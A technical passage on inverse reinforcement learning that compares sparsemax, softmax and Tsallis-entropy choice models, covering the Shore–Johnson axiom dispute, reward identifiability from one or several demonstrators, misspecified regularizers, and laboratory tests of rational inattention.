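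Suppose a trip has ten junctions, each with two roads, one better than the other by 0.5, and the choice at one junction doesn't affect the others. At λ = 1, a sparsemax driver who decides at each junction averages 2.5 wrong turns per trip. A sparsemax driver who chooses among whole routes averages 0.45 and never takes more than one. A softmax driver averages 3.8 in both cases. Gleave and Toyer state the general result for Shannon entropy, which is that maximizing the entropy of whole paths is equivalent to maximizing causal entropy when transitions are deterministic.

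The same question arises when a demonstrator takes several actions at once. In the HalfCheetah experiments with sparse path consistency, each combination of six control settings counted as a single action. If a demonstrator instead sets each joint separately, the same motion takes six smaller choices, and the sparse model would predict different mistakes.

An analyst who is wrong about how the demonstrator divides a decision into stages infers the wrong rewards. If the demonstrator chooses in stages and takes the three actions with probabilities 0.57, 0.32 and 0.11, a one-step analysis puts the worst action 0.46 below the best, when the true gap is 0.7. The opposite mistake causes a larger error. A one-step demonstrator takes the actions with probabilities 0.6, 0.4 and 0. An analyst who assumes two stages infers that the demonstrator always takes the action worth 0.8 at the second stage,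 and concludes that the worst action is worth at least 1 less, which is at most −0.2, although its true value is 0.3.

An analyst may be able to tell from the choices which division is right. In the two-task example, a demonstrator who handles the tasks separately makes both errors about 6% of the time, while one who treats them as a single choice never makes both. The analyst needs records of both tasks together, because separate error rates could also reflect a different λ.

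### Shore and Johnson's axioms

The same issue arises in the analyst's own reasoning. In 1980, John Shore and Rodney Johnson asked what quantity one should maximize to infer a probability distribution from a few known averages. Pressé, Ghosh and colleagues (2013), in *Nonadditive Entropies Yield Probability Distributions with Biases not Warranted by the Data*, present their answer as four axioms:

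- Uniqueness: the data lead to a single distribution.
- Coordinate invariance: describing the outcomes in different coordinates doesn't change the answer.
- Subset independence: it makes no difference whether the analyst treats separate groups of outcomes one at a time or all together.
- System independence: it makes no difference whether the analyst treats unrelated systems separately or jointly, provided that the data don't link them.

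Subset independence implies that the quantity is a sum, Σ f(p), or an increasing function of one. Pressé and colleagues then take system independence to mean that the joint probabilities are products, p_ij = u_i v_j. When the data consist of one average for each system, the first-order condition is

f′(u_i v_j) = μ + αa_i + βb_j,

where a_i and b_j are the measured quantities and μ, α and β are multipliers. The right-hand side is a term for i plus a term for j, so f′ has to turn products into sums. Among smooth functions only the logarithm does this, which makes f(p) equal to −p log p apart from terms that don't affect the maximum.

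Tsallis entropy satisfies subset independence but not system independence. It may seem odd that it passes the first, since subset independence resembles Luce's choice axiom, which sparsemax violates. But Shore and Johnson's analyst holds the averages fixed and lets the multipliers adjust. A chooser's values and λ stay fixed, so the averages adjust. The two-task example shows how much this matters. Suppose an analyst knows only that someone takes the better option 75 per cent of the time in each task:

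| Outcome | Shannon, averages known | Tsallis at q = 2, averages known | Sparsemax chooser at λ = 1, one joint choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better option in both | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Better option in the first only | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| Better option in the second only | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| Worse option in both | 0.06 | 0 | 0 |

When the averages are known, Tsallis entropy reproduces the 75 per cent but still predicts that the errors never coincide. At λ = 1, the joint analysis also infers a reward advantage of 0.25 for the better option, half of what analysing each task separately gives.

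### The dispute over system independence

Pressé and colleagues conclude that any entropy that violates system independence adds structure which the data don't support. Their argument has three premises:

1. If the data don't link two systems, the analyst should infer that they are independent.
2. Given the other axioms, only Shannon entropy, or an increasing function of it, guarantees this.
3. When two systems really do depend on each other, the analyst can represent this through the data or through a prior distribution.

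The example above supports Pressé and colleagues' main claim about Tsallis entropy, but not their formula for the link it creates. The formula makes p_ij proportional to (u_i^(q−1) + v_j^(q−1) − 1)^(1/(q−1)). With q = 2 and probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25 in each task, this yields 0.5, 0, 0 and −0.5. These numbers sum to zero, so no rescaling can turn them into probabilities. Pressé and colleagues fix part of the formula by requiring it to become a product as q approaches 1, but that doesn't determine it at other values of q.

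Tsallis (2015), in *Conceptual Inadequacy of the Shore and Johnson Axioms*, argues that the axioms don't apply to the systems his entropy is meant for. He argues that in a strongly correlated system, one can't give information about the parts without also giving information about how they interact. He classifies systems by how the number of possible states, W, grows with the number of parts, N. Thermodynamics requires entropy to grow in proportion to N. Shannon entropy does this when W grows exponentially, but when W grows only as N^ρ, Tsallis entropy with q = 1 − 1/ρ does it instead.

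Pressé, Ghosh and colleagues (2015), in *Reply to C. Tsallis' Comment*, answer that Shore and Johnson's method can handle interactions of any strength. In the Ising model of magnetism, for example, physicists obtain correlated spins from Shannon entropy by including data on the correlations. Pressé and colleagues also object that the way entropy scales with system size should be a result of inference, and so can't determine which entropy to maximize.

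Even if one accepts Tsallis's argument, it doesn't support sparsemax, because the index 1 − 1/ρ is below 1 for every positive ρ, and no action gets probability zero at an index below 1. Unrelated tasks also fall under Shannon entropy in his classification, because n two-way choices have 2^n combinations, a number that grows exponentially with n.

Jizba and Korbel (2018), in *Maximum Entropy Principle in statistical inference*, accept that independence leads to Shannon entropy but deny that Shore and Johnson's axioms require independence. They point out that having no data on an interaction is different from knowing there is none. They build on a 1995 result by Jos Uffink and conclude that the axioms allow every increasing function of (Σp^q)^(1/(1−q)) with q > 0, a family that includes Tsallis and Rényi entropy. Only a further axiom, "strong system independence", would single out Shannon entropy.

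Unlinked data don't prove that two systems are independent, but the wider class of entropies can violate even a weaker requirement, that analyzing the systems jointly should give the same answer about each as analyzing them separately. For example, one task might have three options with feature values 1, 0.5 and 0 and an average of 0.8, while an unrelated task has two options, of which the better is taken 75 per cent of the time. At q = 2, maximizing Tsallis entropy for the three-option task alone gives probabilities of 0.633, 0.333 and 0.033. Maximizing it for both tasks together changes them to 0.66, 0.28 and 0.06.

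Jizba and Korbel's proof doesn't rule out such cases. It replaces the sum for the joint system with the product of the sums for the two parts, which is valid for independent systems but not in general. If the analyst assumes independence from the start, every entropy in the class gives matching answers to problems with known averages, but Shannon entropy produces that independence without the assumption.

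Some researchers who work with Tsallis entropy agree that it introduces bias. *Overcoming the Artificial Biases for the Nonadditive q-Entropy* (2018) accepts that maximizing it violates the multiplication rule for independent events, and tries to fix this. *A maximum entropy framework for non-exponential distributions* (2015) keeps Shannon entropy and explains power laws through a different, energy-like quantity in the constraints. The equivalent in IRL is to keep softmax and change the reward, which works for a single choice whenever every probability is positive.

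Another disagreement is about which kind of average the data should constrain. *Constraints and relative entropies in nonextensive statistical mechanics* argues that the Shore–Johnson axioms rule out ordinary averages for Tsallis entropy and support averages weighted by p^q. *Generalized molecular chaos hypothesis and H-theorem* (2009) expresses doubt that the axioms apply to strongly correlated systems. Sparse MDPs use ordinary averages because expected reward is an ordinary average.

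### Least squares and newer axioms

Squared error can be derived from axioms. Imre Csiszár's *Why Least Squares and Maximum Entropy? An Axiomatic Approach to Inference for Linear Inverse Problems* (1991) characterizes both methods as ways to select a solution when the data leave many possible. Trésor, van de Laar and de Vries (2026) recount in *Reformulation Invariance and the Axiomatic Foundations of Inference* that he derived several families of distances from separate sets of postulates. One set leads to the Bregman divergences, which include squared distance, another to the f-divergences, which include the chi-squared penalty, and a third to KL divergence alone.

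This matters for sparsemax because its policy is the probability distribution closest to Q/λ in squared distance. Squared distance treats a move from 0.01 to 0 like a move from 0.51 to 0.50. That suits measurements whose zero point is arbitrary, such as positions on a map, but probabilities have a meaningful zero, and the difference between rare and impossible often matters. Least-squares axioms are therefore a better argument for using squared distance to correct noisy measurements than for using it to predict choices.

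Trésor and colleagues start from the principle that equivalent descriptions of a problem should have the same answer, then add requirements in stages. If a method also treats unconnected parts separately and isn't affected by details on which there is no information, it must minimize an f-divergence from a prior. Further requiring that totals and proportions not affect each other leaves only the α-divergences, which correspond to Tsallis and Rényi entropy when the prior is uniform.

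One more requirement leaves only KL divergence, and with it Shannon entropy. Trésor and colleagues illustrate it with a building whose rooms have different rents. If an analyst knows how a floor's total rent divides among its rooms, a correction to the total shouldn't change the inferred proportions of people in those rooms. The same must hold if any other positive weights replace the rents. On this account, Tsallis entropy follows from many of the requirements one might place on consistent inference, and the dispute is over whether this last one is necessary.

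The radio example shows why the prior matters. With the uniform chi-squared penalty, adding the radio to the record leaves the choice of road at 75 per cent, as a method that ignores uninformative detail should. Sparsemax with a fixed λ changes that figure, because its penalty doesn't adjust to the larger number of combinations.

### Whether the axioms bind a demonstrator

Shore and Johnson's axioms are rules for drawing conclusions from limited data, so they apply directly if the regularizer represents the analyst's caution. Suppose an analyst studies two drivers in different cities who have never met, and maximizes Tsallis entropy over their joint choices. With the averages from the two-task example, the analyst would predict that the drivers never make a mistake on the same day. Nothing could justify that prediction, so it is reasonable to require system independence here.

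In practice, an analyst would avoid the absurdity by modelling each driver separately, but the entropy doesn't determine which choices belong together, so the analyst has to judge that. The squared-error guarantee for Tsallis entropy has the same limitation, since the Brier score of a joint forecast is not the sum of the scores of its parts.

If the regularizer describes how the demonstrator chooses, the axioms need not hold. A person has one brain and limited energy, so one task may well affect another. System independence is then a hypothesis about that person, and joint records of several tasks could refute it. For example, someone who allows themselves only one lapse a day would behave much like the joint sparsemax chooser, who never errs twice.

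Most reasons to expect a link between tasks, however, suggest the opposite pattern. Someone who divides attention among ten tasks should make more mistakes in each, whereas joint sparsemax predicts far fewer. Someone who is tired on some days should make several mistakes on those days and few on others. Jizba and Korbel describe a physical counterpart in which particles from a high-energy collision are correlated because the effective temperature varies from one collision to the next. Similar variation in a demonstrator makes errors cluster, which is the pattern for q below 1. An analyst could also represent this variation by letting λ change from day to day in a softmax model, as Pressé and colleagues' third premise would suggest.

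The causal entropy W adds up the entropies of successive states, so unrelated tasks that come one after another get the same sparsemax probabilities as they would alone. Errors in different tasks become linked only when a single state combines the tasks, as when a driver steers while choosing a radio station or a robot moves six joints at once.

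## What rewards can be recovered, and what a wrong regularizer does to them

An analyst who divides a decision into the wrong stages infers the wrong rewards. Suppose the analyst gets the stages right and knows the regularizer, λ and the demonstrator's exact probabilities. The choices then determine every difference in action value within a state if the regularizer has full support, but only some of these differences if it is sparse.

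### Chosen and unchosen actions

For a sparsemax demonstrator, the first-order conditions are

Q(a) = μ + λπ(a) if π(a) > 0,

Q(a) ≤ μ if π(a) = 0.

Two actions that the demonstrator sometimes takes differ in value by λ times the difference in their probabilities π(a). If the demonstrator never takes an action, we know only that its value is at most μ. The same holds for every q above 1, with λkqπ(a)^(q−1)/(q − 1) in place of λπ(a).

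In the running example at λ = 1, the q = 2 formula of Jeon and colleagues gave rewards of −0.16, −0.36, −0.76 and −0.76. Measured from the best action, the results are:

| Action value | True gap | Gap implied by sparsemax choices | Gap from the q = 2 formula | Gap implied by softmax choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | at least 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
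| −1.0 | 2.0 | at least 0.6 | 0.6 | 2.0 |

The third and fourth actions are 1.3 apart, but the formula makes them equal. Under softmax, the log odds would have revealed every gap.

In a sequence of decisions, the analyst also can't tell how much of an action's value comes from its own reward and how much from later states. Jeon and colleagues prove that their reward t(s,a) still fits after "shaping", which adds V(s) − γE[V(s′)] for any function V of the state. They leave open whether other rewards fit too. For a sparse demonstrator, others do. The first-order conditions show that the full set is

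r(s,a) = t(s,a) + V(s) − γE[V(s′)] − β(s,a),

where β(s,a) is zero for actions the demonstrator takes and any number from zero upward for the rest. With Shannon entropy there are no unused actions, so β disappears. Belomestny and colleagues prove that this smaller family is complete for softmax demonstrators.

They then select one member of the family by least squares, weighting each state and action by how often the demonstrator visits the state and takes the action. They present this as a convention, since the demonstrator's choices can't identify a single member. This method would not identify one in the sparse case either, because actions the demonstrator never takes would have no weight.

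### Using the reward somewhere else

These gaps in knowledge matter little for reproducing the demonstrator's behaviour in the same environment, but they matter when an agent has to use the reward in a new one. If the two best actions in the example became unavailable, the sparsemax demonstrator would always take the action worth 0.3 and never the one worth −1.0. A sparsemax agent trained on the formula's rewards would take each action half the time and earn 0.65 less on average.

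The same problem arises when the consequences of actions change. Suppose a driver can take a main road with reward 0 or a bridge with unknown reward b, and the bridge leads into a traffic jam with reward −2, with no discounting. If a sparsemax driver with λ = 1 never takes the bridge, we can infer only that b − 2 is at most −1, so b is at most 1. Both b = 1 and b = −1 fit these choices, but once the jam clears, the driver would always take the bridge if b = 1 and never take it if b = −1. A softmax driver would have taken the bridge occasionally despite the jam, and we could have calculated b from how often that happened.

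The formula gives every unused action the highest reward that fits the demonstrator's choices, so b = 1. An agent trained on these rewards will therefore tend to try actions the demonstrator avoided. An analyst who considers this dangerous can assign lower rewards, but cannot tell from the choices how low they should be.

### Learning from several demonstrators

Observing two demonstrators with the same reward in different environments can remove the ambiguity from shaping. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) studies two softmax demonstrators who share a reward but face different transition probabilities or discount factors. Each demonstrator's policy determines the reward up to one unknown value per state. Setting the two expressions for the reward equal gives one linear equation for every state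 and action, with two unknown values per state.

With |S| states there are 2|S| unknowns, and one degree of freedom, an additive constant in the reward, always remains. Rolland and colleagues prove that the analyst can recover the reward up to that constant if and only if the equations' matrix has rank 2|S| − 1. In 100 randomly generated pairs of environments with 18 states and five actions, the rank was always the required 2 × 18 − 1 = 35.

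In an appendix, they claim that the result holds for any strongly convex, differentiable regularizer Ω. They start from the fact that the policy is the gradient of the convex conjugate Ω* at the action values. They then treat the gradient of Ω as the inverse of this map to recover the action values from the policy, up to an additive term that depends only on the state.

The sparsemax regularizer is strongly convex and differentiable, but this step fails for it because its map from values to probabilities has no inverse. At λ = 1, the values 1.0, 0.8, 0.3 and −1.0 give the probabilities 0.6, 0.4, 0 and 0, and so do the values 1.0, 0.8, 0 and −50.

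Both the argument and its conclusion fail. If neither demonstrator ever takes a particular action in some state, lowering the reward for that action there changes neither policy, so the analyst can't recover the reward up to a constant. The rank condition can still hold, because it depends only on the transitions and discount factors. Rolland and colleagues exclude deterministic demonstrators, whose choices show which action is best but not by how much. But sparsemax at a small λ is deterministic, as in the running example at λ = 0.1, so their general claim includes a case that they exclude.

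The claim holds for full-support regularizers, although the appendix's equation returns the right reward only if it includes the state-dependent terms in Jeon and colleagues' formula. A weaker result holds for sparse regularizers. Only the actions that both demonstrators take give equations linking the two sets of state values. If those equations alone have rank 2|S| − 1, the analyst can recover, up to a common constant, the reward of every action that at least one demonstrator takes. The rewards of the remaining actions still have only upper limits.

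In a grid with 100 states and four actions, this condition requires the two demonstrators to share at least 199 of the 400 state–action pairs, or almost two actions per state on average. Deterministic demonstrators share at most one action per state, so they cannot meet it.

Some rewards cannot be recovered even from many softmax demonstrators. If the weather changes independently of what anyone does, a bonus for every rainy day affects no choice, and Rolland and colleagues prove that it cannot be identified from any number of demonstrators. They found the same problem in a standard model of a firm's investment, where productivity fluctuates independently of the firm's actions. The matrix used to test recoverability had rank 552, and full recovery required 799. The learned reward still gave the right policy in a third environment with larger fluctuations.

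Recovery became exact when the firm's reward was written as a weighted sum of three known features (output, remaining capital and investment). Known features can also be used to infer the rewards of actions that a sparse demonstrator never takes. Suppose each value in the running example is θ times a known feature of 1.0, 0.8, 0.3 or −1.0. The two actions in the support differ by 0.2 in both feature and value, so θ is 1 and the unused actions have values of 0.3 and −1.0. This inference assumes that the same weight applies to all four actions.

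### How much the errors reveal

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour analyze transfer under a steep (full-support) regularizer. They show that if the demonstrator is nearly optimal under the learned reward, that reward is close to the true one, apart from shaping. They also show that if the two rewards are close, an agent trained on the learned reward performs well under the true one. They point out that only the second result holds without steepness. In the running example, changing the worst action's value from −1.0 to −1,000 leaves the sparsemax demonstrator exactly optimal, even though the new reward is far from the true one.

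They find that transfer is easier to guarantee with Tsallis entropy at q = ½ than with Shannon entropy, because heavy-tailed demonstrators take bad actions often enough for an analyst to measure how bad those actions are. With four actions, rewards between −1 and 1, γ = 0.9 and λ = 1, their lower bound on the probability of any action is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁶ for Shannon entropy and 0.00016 for q = ½. Actual probabilities are usually much higher than these worst-case figures, but demonstrators still reveal most about their rewards when q is low and least when q is above 1.

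With limited data, softmax and sparsemax also differ less than the theory suggests. At λ = 0.1, a softmax demonstrator takes the worst of the four actions about once in 550 million choices, so an analyst with a thousand choices will almost certainly never see it. The analyst can then conclude with 95 per cent confidence that the action's probability is below about 0.003, which means its value is at least 0.57 below that of the best action. The true gap is 2.0. As with a sparsemax demonstrator, the analyst has only an upper limit on the action's value.

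Sampling error can reverse the sign of the recovered reward even when the rank condition holds. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour construct an example with a good state and a bad one. The demonstrator's actions have no effect in the first environment and a very small effect in the second. Softmax demonstrators choose almost at random in both, so a reward that favours the bad state explains their behaviour almost as well as the true reward. In a third environment, an agent in the good state can stay or leave. At λ = 1, an agent trained on the reversed reward leaves 64 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent under the true reward.

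They therefore replace the yes-or-no rank condition with an angle that measures how differently the two environments respond to actions. The larger the angle, the smaller their bound on the loss in a new environment. They tested this on a grid where wind pushed one demonstrator north and the other east, using between a thousand and a million demonstrations from each. Stronger wind increased the angle, and the learned rewards transferred better.

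### One choice outside the support

So far the analyst has known the demonstrator's probabilities or estimated them directly. More often, the analyst chooses a few reward weights to make the recorded choices as likely as possible. Under a sparse regularizer, some weights give certain actions zero probability, and if the demonstrator chose such an action even once, the likelihood of the whole record is zero. Lin and colleagues note that maximum likelihood remains valid, since those weights are just ruled out, but the search is difficult because it may start from or pass through them.

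Rejecting weights that give an observed action zero probability can do more damage than the difficult search. In the feature example, with a true weight of θ = 1 and λ = 1, a demonstrator might choose a thousand times, taking the first action 600 times, the second 399 times and the fourth once, by mistake. Sparsemax gives the fourth action positive probability only if its shortfalls from the other three add up to less than λ. They add up to 5.1θ, so θ must be below 0.196. The maximum-likelihood weight is 0.195, about a fifth of the true one. At that weight, the third action has a probability of a quarter, although the demonstrator never took it.

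Lin and colleagues use a different measure of fit, the Fenchel–Young loss, which earlier work by Blondel and colleagues developed for machine learning. If the demonstrator takes action a, the loss is

Ω*(Q) − Q(a),

where Ω* is again the convex conjugate of the regularizer. In the running example Ω*(Q) is 1.16, so the losses for the four actions are 0.16, 0.36, 0.86 and 2.16. The loss for an action outside the support is larger but finite. For Shannon entropy, the loss equals λ times the negative log-likelihood, so softmax estimates stay the same.

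The loss is convex in the reward weights if the regularizer is fixed and the reward is linear in those weights. The negative log-likelihood is not always convex, as Lin and colleagues show with their Cauchy model. The slope of the loss with respect to each action's value is the action's predicted probability minus its observed frequency. At the minimum, each feature's predicted average therefore equals its observed average, the condition Lee and colleagues imposed in their Tsallis imitation method.

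A second remedy keeps the likelihood but adds a lapse probability ε. The demonstrator follows the sparse policy most of the time and picks uniformly among all n actions otherwise, so the probability of action a becomes

(1 − ε)π(a) + ε/n.

For the record with one slip, the three methods give these results:

| Method | Estimated θ (true value 1) | Predicted probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 0.195 | 0.39, 0.35, 0.25, 0.0007 |
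| Fenchel–Young loss | 0.91 | 0.59, 0.41, 0, 0 |
| Maximum likelihood with ε = 0.01 | 1.01 | 0.60, 0.40, 0.0025, 0.0025 |

The lapse rate hardly affects the estimate here. Even a rate of one in a trillion would give nearly the same result as 0.01, because the other 999 choices fit θ near 1 so much better.

The Fenchel–Young loss is more sensitive to how bad the mistake was. If the fourth action's feature were −100 instead of −1.0, the same slip would lower the estimate to 0.46, because it would pull down the average feature that the model has to match. The lapse model would still give 1.01, since it treats the slip as uninformative about the reward. That assumption is right for a slip of the hand but wrong if the demonstrator wanted the fourth action on that occasion.

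Neither remedy recovers the missing rewards. Lin and colleagues prove that any values that minimize the expected Fenchel–Young loss reproduce the true choice probabilities, provided the model can generate them, but under a sparse rule more than one set of values can do this. The Fenchel–Young loss doesn't protect against slips either if the analyst estimates a separate value for each action. Minimizing it matches every observed frequency, as maximum likelihood does, and puts the fourth action 0.599 below the best. The third action, which the demonstrator never took, comes out at least 0.6 below the best, so a single slip makes the fourth action, which is actually the worst, look slightly better than the third.

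### Reading softmax choices as sparsemax

Now suppose the analyst has the wrong regularizer. The demonstrator takes the four actions by softmax at λ = 1, with probabilities 0.41, 0.33, 0.20 and 0.06. An analyst who assumes sparsemax infers the gaps from differences in probability:

| True gap from the best action | Inferred gap, λ = 1 | Inferred gap, λ = 2.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.07 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.56 |
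| 2.0 | 0.35 | 0.95 |

The inferred rewards rank the actions correctly, but all the gaps between them are too small. Raising λ to 2.7 corrects the smallest gap but leaves the largest at less than half its true size. Under sparsemax, the inferred gap between two actions the demonstrator takes is λ times the difference in their probabilities, so it is always less than λ. Very bad actions therefore look only moderately bad if the demonstrator ever takes them. For example, if the fourth action were worth −10 and the demonstrator took it once in a very long record, the inferred gap at λ = 1 would be 0.43, while the true gap would be 11.

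This error would not affect an agent that only has to pick the best of these four actions, but it could mislead one that has to weigh risks. Suppose the agent can either take the third action or accept a gamble with an even chance of the best or the worst action. The true expected reward is 0.3 for the third action and 0 for the gamble. Under the inferred rewards, the third action is 0.21 below the best action and the gamble is only 0.18 below, so the agent gambles. Changing λ would not help, because it multiplies both gaps by the same factor.

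### Reading sparse choices as softmax

The opposite mistake is to fit a softmax model to a sparsemax demonstrator. Suppose the demonstrator takes the first two actions 60 and 40 per cent of the time and never takes the other two. Softmax at λ = 1 gives a reward gap of log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, between the first two, which is twice the true gap. Its reward estimates for the two unused actions go to minus infinity unless something bounds them.

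Analysts usually stop them by smoothing, for example by adding a small number to every count. The inferred gap then depends on that number and on the size of the record:

| Recorded choices | Gap of each unused action, adding 1 to every count | Adding 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.1 | 8.7 |
| 1,000 | 6.4 | 11.0 |
| 10,000 | 8.7 | 13.3 |

The true gaps are 0.7 and 2.0. More data make the estimates worse, and nothing in the record distinguishes the third action from the fourth. A penalty on large rewards or a limit on the size of a network's outputs would stop the estimates at different points, but these would be equally unrelated to the demonstrator's values.

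An agent with these rewards is too cautious about actions the demonstrator never took. Suppose it must take either the third action once or the second action five times. Compared with always taking the best action, the former loses 0.7 in true reward and the latter loses 1.0. When the rewards are inferred from a thousand choices, with 1 added to every count, these losses become 6.4 and 2.0, so the agent takes the second action five times, which is the worse option.

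A wrong regularizer does less damage when the reward has few free parameters. With the single feature from before, a softmax fit can't lower the third and fourth values separately. The fitted weight is about 4.35 instead of 1, as in the earlier feature-matching example, which multiplies all the gaps by the same factor. An agent that maximizes this reward without a regularizer behaves correctly in the old environment and in any new one where the same feature determines the reward.

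### When the inferred reward has the wrong optimal policy

These examples suggest judging a wrong regularizer by whether the inferred reward still has the right optimal policies. Skalse and Abate use this test in their 2024 paper on partial identifiability and misspecification, where they work out how far demonstrators may depart from an assumed behavioural model before the inferences go wrong. One of their theorems covers an analyst who assumes that demonstrators choose by a softmax over ordinary action values, which don't include the entropy of later choices. This analyst gets the optimal policies right for any demonstrator who takes every action with positive probability and takes the best actions most often.

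Softmax gives the highest value to the most frequent action, so the analyst identifies the best action in every state even if all the gaps between values are wrong. A sparse demonstrator doesn't meet the theorem's conditions, because softmax can't assign an action zero probability. The guarantee also covers only the environment in which the demonstrator acted, so it doesn't rule out errors like the one in the gamble above.

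Soft and sparse MDPs include the entropy of later choices, and there a wrong regularizer can reverse the inferred optimal policy. Suppose road A leads to a junction with four equally good exits and road B leads straight on, with no discounting and λ = 1. B's reward is 0.2 higher than A's, and all later rewards are zero. A softmax demonstrator values the junction at log 4, about 1.39, and so takes A 77 per cent of the time.

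An analyst who assumes a sparse MDP infers from these frequencies that A has an advantage of 0.53. Under that model, the junction accounts for only 0.375 of this advantage, so the analyst credits the remaining 0.16 to A's own reward. An agent that maximizes the inferred reward takes A, although B is better.

The reverse mistake can also change which option appears to have the higher reward. If A's own reward is 0.2 higher than B's and the demonstrator follows a sparse MDP, A's total advantage is 0.575 and the demonstrator chooses A 79 per cent of the time. An analyst who assumes softmax infers a total advantage of 1.31, subtracts 1.39 for the value of the junction and concludes that B's reward is higher by 0.08. In both cases the analyst can't fix the error by adjusting λ, because λ multiplies both the inferred advantage and the value of the junction.

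The regularizer's role in planning is therefore at least as important as its role in a single choice. An analyst could fit the frequencies at every junction perfectly and still rank the roads wrongly, because the two models make different assumptions about how much demonstrators value having options. Data from a second environment could expose the mistake. If three of the four exits closed, the softmax demonstrator would switch from preferring A to preferring B and take A only 45 per cent of the time, while an analyst using the sparse model would predict 58 per cent.

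### Inference without a choice rule

Another response to misspecification is to stop assuming a choice rule. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, require only an upper limit on how much reward each demonstrator loses compared with an optimal policy. A reward is feasible if the demonstrator's loss under it stays within that limit. With several demonstrators, the analyst keeps the rewards feasible for all of them. The method can handle zero probabilities because it uses average reward and never takes a logarithm.

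Kim and colleagues prove that the feasible set never grows as demonstrators are added. They also give conditions under which it approaches the set of rewards that make the true optimal policy optimal. This can happen even when no demonstrator is close to optimal, if the demonstrators' mistakes are varied enough and their declared limits tight enough to rule out the wrong rewards.

They compare this with a softmax method that gives each demonstrator a fixed λ based on the same limit. For some data sets, their own error bound is arbitrarily small, while under every reward the softmax method can return, the true optimal policy is suboptimal by at least a fixed amount. The softmax method can go wrong because it tends to give high rewards to whatever demonstrators do often, including their common mistakes. The proof shows that such data sets exist, but not how common they are in practice.

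Dropping the choice rule also discards the information that action frequencies carry about the reward. In the running example, the sparsemax demonstrator loses 0.08 on average. If the analyst knows only that the average loss is at most 0.08, the true values are feasible, but so are four equal values and values that put the fourth action 0.08 above the other three. Kim and colleagues also fix the overall scale of the reward, but they acknowledge that constant rewards remain feasible. They add further criteria for choosing among the remaining rewards.

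The limit on each demonstrator's loss is also an assumption about the demonstrator. If the analyst sets it too low, the method may exclude the true reward, and if it is too high, the feasible set does little to narrow down the reward. But the limit is a weaker assumption than a complete choice rule and may be easier to check, for instance by having someone score a sample of the demonstrations.

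## Whether people's choices look sparse

No finite record of choices can show that a person takes an action with probability exactly zero. Suppose a softmax chooser with λ = 1 repeatedly picks between two options that differ in value by 7. The odds of an error are e⁻⁷, or about 0.09 per cent of trials. To rule out that error rate with 95 per cent confidence, an experimenter needs about 3,300 trials without an error, which takes about four and a half hours at five seconds a trial. Even then, the person might err once in a million trials.

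The shape of the choice rule is much easier to test than whether a probability is exactly zero. The table gives the probability of taking the worse option, with λ set so that all four rules respond equally to very small gaps between the options (λ = 1 for softmax). The last column adds a third option as good as the better one.

| Rule | Gap of 1 | Gap of 2 | Gap of 4 | Gap of 1, with a second good option |
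|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tsallis, q = 1/2 | 0.28 | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.19 |
| Softmax | 0.27 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.16 |
| Tsallis, q = 3/2 | 0.26 | 0.07 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Sparsemax | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At a gap of 2, softmax predicts an error 12 per cent of the time, so 24 trials without an error are enough to reject it. At larger gaps softmax predicts fewer errors, so rejecting it takes more trials. The best place to test a sparse rule is therefore just beyond its cutoff, which the experimenter must first estimate from choices at smaller gaps.

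Changing which options are available works about as well. If adding a second good option stops someone from ever taking the worse one, 18 trials are enough to reject softmax. This comparison also tests Luce's choice axiom. The added option must not be a near-copy of the first good one, because people may treat copies as a single option.

Pooling different people's choices can also mislead. Suppose half of a group follows softmax with λ = 0.5 and half with λ = 2. The group errs 14 per cent of the time at a gap of 2 and 2.4 per cent at a gap of 6. A single softmax rule that matches the first figure predicts only 0.5 per cent at the larger gap, so the group seems to have heavier tails than any of its members. A group of sparsemax choosers keeps making errors until the gap exceeds the cutoff of its least careful member.

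### Errors when attention is costly

*Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention* (Dean and Neligh, 2018) reports four laboratory experiments with students at New York University and Columbia. In each trial, the subject saw 100 red and blue balls and chose an action whose payoff depended on how many were red. Subjects had no time limit, so they could have avoided errors by counting.

The second experiment measured how errors shrink as the stakes rise. The screen showed either 49 or 51 red balls, with equal probability, and the 52 subjects had to say which. A correct answer earned 5, 40, 70 or 95 points, each worth a 1 per cent chance of winning $40. Dean and Neligh paid in chances because, under expected-utility theory, the value of a chance of a prize is proportional to its probability, while the value of money need not be proportional to the amount. Each subject faced every reward level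 50 times.

Average accuracy rose only from 67 per cent for a reward of 5 points to 75 per cent for 95. If attention costs follow Shannon entropy, choices in this task follow softmax, and the log odds of a correct answer should be proportional to the reward. A softmax chooser who is right 67 per cent of the time for 5 points should be right 99.7 per cent of the time for 40, but the observed figure was 71 per cent. Sparsemax fits even worse, because it predicts no errors above 15 points.

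Softmax still responds too quickly when Dean and Neligh fit it to all four rewards. Calibrating the rules at the smallest reward therefore exaggerates their errors but does not fully account for them. Pooling subjects does not fully account for them either, because when Dean and Neligh compared pairs of reward levels within individual subjects, accuracy rose significantly more slowly than the Shannon cost implies in 66 of 221 comparisons and significantly faster in 8.

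They then fitted a generalized entropy cost with one extra parameter, ρ, which corresponds to q = 2 − ρ in the notation used here. The cost applies to the beliefs a subject reaches, but in this symmetric task it works like a regularizer on the probabilities of a right and a wrong answer. They estimated ρ at 13.4, so q is about −11, far below the sparse range of q > 1. (Tsallis entropy is convex at negative q, but Dean and Neligh's formula has a different scaling constant that keeps the cost usable.) At this value of q, doubling the reward reduces errors by only about 5 per cent.

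The experiment does not establish that people have q = −11. Average accuracy stayed between 67 and 75 per cent, so the data provide little evidence about how errors behave when they are rare. A different model, which raises the Shannon cost to a power of about 4.2, fitted equally well. Neither model allows perfect accuracy at a finite reward.

The fourth experiment gave a very different estimate of ρ, 1.05, which is close to Shannon entropy. Its 23 subjects earned $10 for correctly saying whether the number of red balls was above 50, and that number varied more widely. The two results are compatible because the reward never changed in the fourth experiment, so its data contained no information about how errors respond to stakes. When Dean and Neligh fitted both experiments together, they estimated ρ at 13.0.

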